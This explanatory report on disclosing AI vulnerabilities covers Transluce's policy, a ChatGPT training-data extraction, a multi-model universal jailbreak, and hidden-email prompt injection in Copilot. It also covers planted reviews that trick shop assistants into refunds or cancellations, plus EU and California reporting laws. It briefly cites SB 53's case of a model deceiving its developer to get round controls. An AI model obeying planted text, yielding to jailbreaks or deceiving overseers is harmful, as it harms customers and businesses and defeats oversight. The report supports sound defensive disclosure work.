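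In its HackerOne bounty policy, Anthropic fully supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities in its code and says it will never try to stop them from reporting similar ones to other companies. When Anthropic finds bugs in other companies' software, its new policy generally allows full technical details to be published 30 days after a patch. Biological jailbreaks deserve more caution than either kind of bug, but the company could still set a date for releasing the less dangerous details. Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute want more research on questions including how public such programmes should be, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

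### Publishing behavioural problems at once

Some flaws need no embargo because users can protect themselves as soon as they know about them. If the retailer's assistant gives customers the wrong returns deadline, announcing the error doesn't help attackers, while keeping it secret for a month means more customers return their purchases too late.

Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model that an independent auditor has certified as unbiased. Someone later finds that it is biased against a group the auditor didn't examine. Members of that group need to know, and so does anyone using the model to make decisions about them. Cattell and colleagues also think the vendor deserves a chance to respond and fix the problem, so they don't call for immediate publication in every case.

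A report published immediately may be wrong. Models make mistakes, and a researcher may have picked ten bad answers out of thousands that were mostly good. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report of bias can itself be biased, and that outsiders may have no way to tell. The researcher can reduce this risk by publishing how many times she tried, how she chose her questions and how often the model failed. She can also send the company a draft a few days before publishing to catch errors, without giving it a veto.

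### Transluce's rules for different flaws

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, combines several of these positions. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, sorts flaws into two categories, partly by whether anyone can fix them.

| | Security vulnerability | Behavioural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable; could soon cause concrete harm by giving attackers meaningful help; has a specific fix that is feasible | Most other problems with a model's behaviour or safeguards |
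| Examples | Ordinary security holes, universal jailbreaks, severe failures of cyber or biological safeguards | Flattery, manipulation, deception, extremism, hate speech, harm to users' mental health |
| Does the developer hear first? | Generally yes | Transluce decides case by case |
| Longest wait before publication | Generally 60 days for a publicly available system | No set period |

Transluce and the developer can agree to extend the 60 days if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the flaw may affect other companies' systems, Transluce may tell those companies too.

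For a behavioural flaw, Transluce considers whether a specific fix is feasible or the problem is an unsolved scientific one. It also considers whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw within a reasonable notice period, and whether keeping it secret in the meantime would help or hurt the public. For instance, publication might help people choose a safer product without being of much use to attackers.

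An embargo gives a developer time to fix a problem before publication. If no fix is coming, the delay only keeps users uninformed. This gives developers a reason to respond to reports in specific terms, since a company that dismisses a problem as a general limitation of language models weakens its own case for advance notice.

There are five kinds of exception:

- Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make dangerous weapons. It mentions open-weight models in particular, because nobody can recall the copies.
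- It may keep back some attack prompts so that it can later test whether a fix works on prompts the developer hasn't seen.
- It may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
- Agreements that it signs to get special access to a system may override the policy.
- It may remove personal information.

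The unrequested refunds are easy to classify because the flaw is reproducible, it could cost the retailer thousands of dollars a day, and requiring a confirmation click would fix it. Transluce would normally tell the retailer first and publish within 60 days. The wrong returns deadline involves no attacker, so it is a behavioural flaw. The retailer could fix it in an afternoon, which is a reason for a short notice period, perhaps a day.

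The model's tendency to obey planted text is harder to classify. It can help a thief as much as the refund bug did, but it has no specific fix. Read literally, the definition would therefore exclude it from the security category, and the usual promise to tell the developer first would not apply. Universal jailbreaks raise the same problem, yet Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities. A better test would be whether the developer can do anything useful in 60 days, such as blocking the known attack, even if it can't remove the underlying weakness.

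Transluce also judges feasibility as an outsider and may not know what the developer has already tried. The policy relies heavily on words like "generally" and "may", so its value will depend on how Transluce applies it. It is still clearer than most, and developers can see which arguments would justify more time.

### The training data in ChatGPT

In July 2023, a team that included Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, then both at Google DeepMind, found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorised in training, some of which contained real people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages with about $200 worth of queries. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

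The researchers published the technique and its success rates but blacked out personal details in their examples. Within about a week, ChatGPT was responding to some attempts to use it with a warning that the request might break OpenAI's rules.

The model still contained the memorised text. As the researchers explained in their account, a filter can catch a particular kind of request, but another request might still bring the text out. Removing it would probably have meant training a new model.

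Publishing after 90 days was reasonable here. OpenAI had time to block the known technique, and waiting for a full repair could have kept the finding secret indefinitely. The technique had failed on the other companies' production models the team tested, so publishing it was less likely to expose those companies' users. Other developers learned that a chatbot can look safe in ordinary conversation and still reveal its training data. The people whose personal information ChatGPT had memorised gained the least, since they couldn't remove that information.

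### A jailbreak for several companies' models

Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak, which got only an automated reply from xAI, shows what can happen without a common deadline. He found it in September 2025 while doing other safety research, and within about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. That month he began reporting it to the developers for which he could find a reporting channel.

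In 2026 he published a limited account. He named the 23 models he had tested, gave their success rates on 179 dangerous requests, and listed in general terms the already published techniques that the jailbreak combined. He withheld the prompt, how its parts fitted together, and any usable details from the models' answers. Developers and government AI institutes could ask for a fuller private report.

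By then, the newer Claude models he tested gave no fully harmful answers to the jailbreak, and Grok had become much more resistant. Nobody has confirmed that his report to xAI contributed to Grok's improvement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered most of the requests about cyberattacks.

Barton-Cooper worried that publishing even the success rates might direct attackers to the weakest models. That is a real risk, but a customer choosing a model for a sensitive job has no other way to learn which models resist a known attack. Secrecy had also become less valuable, because another jailbreaker had independently developed a similar prompt and posted it.

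The two cases justify different amounts of detail. The ChatGPT technique mostly revealed memorised text, and OpenAI could filter the known requests. The jailbreak could make several companies' models produce instructions for weapons, and some of those models remained vulnerable. Publishing its prompt would have given attackers a working tool, while the success rates were enough to show customers and developers that the problem was real.

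### What the retailer should release

The retailer can set a 30-day limit for flaws in its own code because it can change that code without waiting for anyone to install a patch. For flaws in the model, it can ask the provider to respond within 60 days, the limit Transluce uses. If thieves are already exploiting a flaw, the retailer should switch off the refund tool and then tell customers what to watch for.

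The researcher's talk falls under "partial fix" in the table. She can say that the assistant tried to issue unrequested refunds in 7 of 50 test sessions, and that the retailer's code now blocks them. She should wait up to 60 days before naming the model, and leave the review's wording off her slides because it might still work at another shop.

The table covers flaws that somebody could exploit. The retailer should publicly correct a wrong returns deadline the same day and publish the questions that produced the wrong answer.

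| State of the fix | Existence | Affected products | Class of weakness | Success rates | Full prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has confirmed the flaw yet | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait | No |
| Confirmed, with a fix under way | Within 30 days for code, 60 for the model | At the same time | At the same time, in general terms | Wait for the fix or the deadline | No |
| No fix yet, and thieves are using the flaw | Now | Now | Now, with advice for customers | Wait | No |
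| Partial fix | Yes | The assistant now; the model after its provider responds or 60 days pass | Yes | Yes, before and after, with the number of tries | Only in private, to developers who need to test their own systems |
| Complete fix, confirmed by retesting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | After 30 days, if they don't work on other companies' products |
| The company responsible won't fix it | Yes, after telling that company | Yes | Yes, with steps users can take | Yes, in rough terms | No |

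## Notifying other developers, coordinators and authorities

The confirmation click stopped the unrequested refunds at only one retailer. Suppose a hotel-booking company gives the researcher permission to test its assistant, which runs on the same model as the retailer's. She plants a similar review, and the assistant cancels her test booking. She then gets the same result from a third company's assistant, which runs on another provider's model. The flaw affects three application developers and two model providers, and the retailer deals with only one of the other four companies.

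| Who should hear | Why | What to send | Who can reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's model provider | Only it can retrain the model | The full prompt, the model version and the test results | The retailer |
| The second model provider | Its model has the same weakness | The same | The researcher or a coordinator |
| Other application developers | They can add a confirmation step at once | The type of weakness and the remedy, without the prompt | The model providers, which know their own customers |
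| Affected customers | Somebody has changed their orders | What happened and what the retailer has done about it | The retailer |
| A coordinator | It can contact companies the retailer has never heard of | The full report | Anyone |
| An authority | The law may require it, and the authority may know of similar attacks | Whatever the law asks for | Whoever the law binds |

The model provider is best placed to warn other application developers. Each request it receives lists the application's tools, so where its contracts allow, it could first warn companies whose assistants can move money or cancel bookings. The retailer could ask for a contract term requiring the provider to pass on warnings from other customers.

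Without such help, the researcher has to do most of the work of reporting. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the forms for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's bounty and one coordinator had at least 30 required fields in total, compared with six in FLARE-AI's single form. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that developers had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators.

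### What CERT/CC does when many companies are affected

The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 it has taken reports of software vulnerabilities, helped affected vendors agree on fixes and an embargo, and published advisories once the fixes were out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely under this arrangement. CERT/CC has long published by default after 45 days, even without a patch.

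For the planted reviews, CERT/CC could contact both model providers and the three application developers, give them all the same disclosure date, and publish one advisory recommending that other companies require confirmation before an assistant acts. The second provider would be more likely to reply to CERT/CC than to a researcher it doesn't know.

Listing everyone affected would be much harder. If a bug is in shared software, a vendor can check whether its product includes that software. The planted-review flaw is dangerous only when an application feeds strangers' text to a model and also lets the model do something harmful, and CERT/CC can't see how thousands of companies have set up their assistants. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on vulnerability disclosure from disclose.io, says that one finding, such as the universal jailbreak the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5, may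 affect every company that uses the model, and that report forms, severity scores and disclosure timelines weren't designed for that.

CERT/CC's form accepts reports about any company's system and lets reporters stay anonymous. It covers only vulnerabilities, so a report that an application gave the wrong returns deadline would have to go elsewhere.

### When an AI flaw can get a CVE number

A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a vulnerability, so engineers at different companies can tell whether they are discussing the same bug. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the numbers, and many large vendors do this for their own products. A flaw generally qualifies for a number if it is in an identifiable product and an attacker could use it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability.

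Flaws in AI products can receive CVE numbers. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant leak a user's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE number refers only to Copilot, so other companies can't learn from it whether the same trick works on their assistants.

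The system works less well for the weaknesses in the researcher's report:

- The missing consent check is an ordinary security flaw, but only the retailer runs that code, so a catalogue entry would help almost nobody else.
- The model's tendency to obey planted text affects many products. An entry normally lists which versions are vulnerable and which are fixed, but a retrained model may still obey 1% of the time.
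- The jailbreak that produced attack code doesn't damage the assistant's own data or availability. Any victims would be elsewhere.

A flaw that gets a CVE number may still not get a severity rating. NIST runs a database that adds scores and product details to CVE entries, and many companies use them to decide what to patch first. According to *Policy Pulse*, NIST stopped routinely doing this for every entry in April 2026. It now prioritizes bugs that attackers are known to be exploiting and bugs in software that is critical or used by the federal government. About 29,000 older entries have no scheduled date for this work. A company that waits for NIST's score before acting on an AI vulnerability may never receive one.

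### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The largest developers can also warn each other privately. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind one of the jailbreak rating scales, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement regularly to share jailbreak data and defences, much as companies share crash data from self-driving cars.

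They also ask the companies to publish how much they use the agreement, because outsiders know very little about this. Barton-Cooper still reported his 2025 jailbreak to developers one at a time. The developers may have discussed it with each other afterwards, but he had no way to tell. The Forum could publish two figures that wouldn't help an attacker: how many flaws members share, and how long it typically takes for the last member to learn of a flaw after the first one does.

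The agreement covers member firms, so the hotel company would not receive warnings directly through it. Even if every member shared every jailbreak the same day, application developers would still depend on their own providers to tell them.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, after an identity check. The clearinghouse would rate it on a scale developed with the leading AI companies, and outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers could also use it to share training data for classifiers. After the embargo, the researcher would get public credit and a bounty,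 and the clearinghouse would publish how often each model was jailbroken, how serious the jailbreaks were and how long the fixes took.

Such an organisation would solve several problems, including developers' power to assess their own failures, but it would be hard to run.

**Funding.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have participating developers pay the bounties. If developers also paid the staff, the clearinghouse would depend on money from the companies it grades, and a company unhappy with its ratings could threaten to leave. Government funding has risks too. The CVE programme runs on a US government contract that was extended by only 11 months in 2025, which led supporters to set up a foundation that could take over. A fixed fee, paid several years in advance, would make it harder for a company or government to put pressure on the clearinghouse.

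Each additional recipient of a jailbreak could leak it. If, for illustration, each recipient has a 99% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 95% with five recipients but only 61% with 50. The clearinghouse should therefore send full prompts only to model providers that need to reproduce the attack, and send application developers a general description with advice.

The clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves and spies. The EU now has a similar problem with its platform for reporting exploited software flaws. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls that platform "an extraordinary target". The clearinghouse could reduce the damage from a break-in by storing prompts separately from reports and deleting the models' dangerous answers once specialists have rated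 them. It would still need to keep some prompts for retesting.

**Lawsuits.** A shared list of known flaws would add to developers' fear of negligence claims. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI as evidence that companies worry about liability. They note that it testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later retreated from that position.

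Under EU rules for software flaws, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase the notifier's liability. A clearinghouse could ask legislators for similar protection. This would protect only the act of reporting, so a victim might still use a report's contents to show that a company knew about a flaw and left it open for a year. That seems fair, because a law that made such evidence unusable would encourage companies to file reports and then do nothing.

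A new organisation may not be needed at first. FLARE-AI already sends reports into CERT/CC's process, and two of its co-authors work at CERT. CERT/CC could handle many injection flaws now, and a smaller specialist body could rate and store jailbreaks that are too dangerous to circulate. Both would still need developers to take part.

### What the law requires

All the arrangements described so far are voluntary. The table covers three laws, as they stood in early December 2026, that require some companies to report AI problems to a government. It lists the EU AI Act twice because the act has separate rules for systems and for models.

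| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Does a jailbreak count if nobody has been harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software or connected devices supplied in the EU | Malicious exploitation of a vulnerability, or a severe security incident | A warning in 24 hours and details in 72, then a final report | Not if only researchers have used it; possibly if a criminal has |
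| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread harms | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |

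### The Cyber Resilience Act and the retailer's app

The reporting duties in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules take effect in December 2027. The act defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. A retailer that offers a shopping app in the EU could therefore count as a manufacturer.

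Under the act, a product includes any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs for one of its functions. A website that doesn't support such a product is outside the act. So the act probably covers the support assistant in the retailer's app, but not the same assistant on an ordinary web page. It is less clear whether the act covers the assistant's model. Another company built the model, and the act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, but the retailer chose the model and wrote its instructions.

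A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The researcher's tests don't trigger this duty, because she had permission and meant no harm. If a seller plants a review to trigger refunds in the app, the manufacturer probably has to report the vulnerability, even if the retailer recovers all the money.

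If an analyst becomes reasonably certain at 10 a.m. on Monday that this has happened, the retailer has to send an early warning by 10 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notice by 10 a.m. on Thursday. Its final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so even a partial fix starts the 14-day period. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notice.

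The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu notes that the EU's reporting platform doesn't yet record when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The retailer should keep its own record of that time and of what the analyst knew then.

The notice goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but isn't published. The team normally shares it with its counterparts in other affected countries, but may delay this while a coordinated disclosure is under way. Even under an embargo, the retailer has to tell affected users about the exploited flaw and anything they can do to protect themselves. If the retailer is too slow, the authorities can tell them instead.

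The act also lets anyone report a vulnerability or a near miss voluntarily. If the second model provider ignored the researcher, she could write to a national team. Reporting voluntarily creates no new duties for her, but it doesn't protect her from a criminal investigation.

### The AI Act's delayed rules

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak isn't a serious incident until it has led to one of these outcomes.

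The European Union amended the act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses, such as biometric identification, now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026 if Article 113, the provision that sets the start dates, is read literally. But the amendment did postpone the section that determines which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether any company has a duty under Article 73 today. The retailer's assistant answers questions about kettles and is unlikely to be high-risk under either set of rules, so the retailer can probably ignore the problem.

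Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. The power to fine these providers took effect a year later. The European Commission has published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

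If planted reviews caused losses at many shops, the model provider would have to decide whether the total amounted to serious harm to property, because the definition sets no minimum amount. One shop's loss of $5,460 a day almost certainly wouldn't qualify, but the combined loss of forty such shops, $218,400 a day, might.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It doesn't cover the retailer or the developer of a dangerous model trained with less computation.

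The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (its trained parameters), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

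Only the last of these can occur without harm, and it concerns the model's own behaviour, so it doesn't cover an outsider's jailbreak. An analysis for the California State Assembly summarises the threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The forty shops would take over 12 years to lose that much, and even then a slow series of refund frauds wouldn't be the single event the law describes. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* adds that the definition excludes information a model gives out if a substantially similar version is already public.

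Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and McGuireWoods (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Members of the public can report incidents too. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised annual summaries, but these will contain little about jailbreaks if companies don't have to report them until people have died.

### Applying the laws to three cases

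| What happened | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher triggers four refunds in tests | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| A seller uses a planted review against customers of the retailer's app | The retailer probably has to report | Probably no duty | No duty |
| A jailbroken frontier model helps someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon | Unclear | The model provider has to report | The model provider has to report |

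The Cyber Resilience Act was written with break-ins in mind, so it is unclear how it applies to the last case. The act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which could include a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks. If the provider offers the model through its own phone app, the model may be part of a product the act covers. But the attacker was a customer using his own account, so lawyers could dispute whether he exploited the system "without permission of the system owner". If a court decided that he did, providers might have to report every jailbreak that a criminal used successfully, perhaps hundreds a week. Otherwise, the act would not cover some of the most dangerous misuse of AI.

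None of the reporting duties in the table requires the retailer to warn the hotel company. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to report a vulnerability in a component to whoever makes or maintains it. This duty would cover the model only if a model accessed over the internet counts as a component, which is also unsettled. The retailer should tell its provider now rather than wait for lawyers to settle the question.

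### How a government should handle a reported jailbreak

Governments also need a procedure for when they learn of a serious jailbreak, as the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 showed. CNAS published recommendations for the US government on 26 June 2026, while the model was still offline.

It recommends that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency (NSA) meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The balance can shift quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak of its new classifiers. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated attack that needed no access to a model's internal workings.

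CAISI and the NSA would also run a permanent process for handling new jailbreaks. Staff would reproduce each attack and its variants, try them on other companies' models, rate the severity on four axes, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure.

| Axis | Lower severity | Higher severity |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Works for one prompt | Works across several subject areas |
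| Depth | Works for a single exchange | Works through long tasks that the model carries out as an agent |
| Unlocks | Gives access to minor or already available abilities | Gives access to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team can do it | Anyone can copy a published prompt |

Three of CNAS's axes resemble those in Anthropic's and the Frontier Model Forum's scales. Depth is a useful addition, because a jailbreak that fails after one answer helps little in a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps. Unlike the two industry scales, CNAS's axes also apply to biological and chemical weapons. However, they leave out how often the jailbreak works, so an attack that succeeds once in 100 tries could get the same rating as one that always succeeds.

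Testing the attack on other companies' models is probably the most valuable step. In the Fable 5 dispute, CAISI could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with rival models and given officials an independent result before they decided on an export order.

CNAS would then match the response to the rating. Besides changes to the model, it suggests helping likely targets defend themselves. If a jailbreak made attacks on hospital networks easier, for example, the government could help hospitals secure those networks while the developer worked on a fix.

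The proposal doesn't require developers to report jailbreaks, and it sets no deadline for the government's assessment. Giving officials the power to authorise disclosure could also let them block researchers from publishing, especially since the NSA is an intelligence agency and might prefer to keep a jailbreak of a foreign company's model secret. A fixed publication date for the general finding would limit that power.
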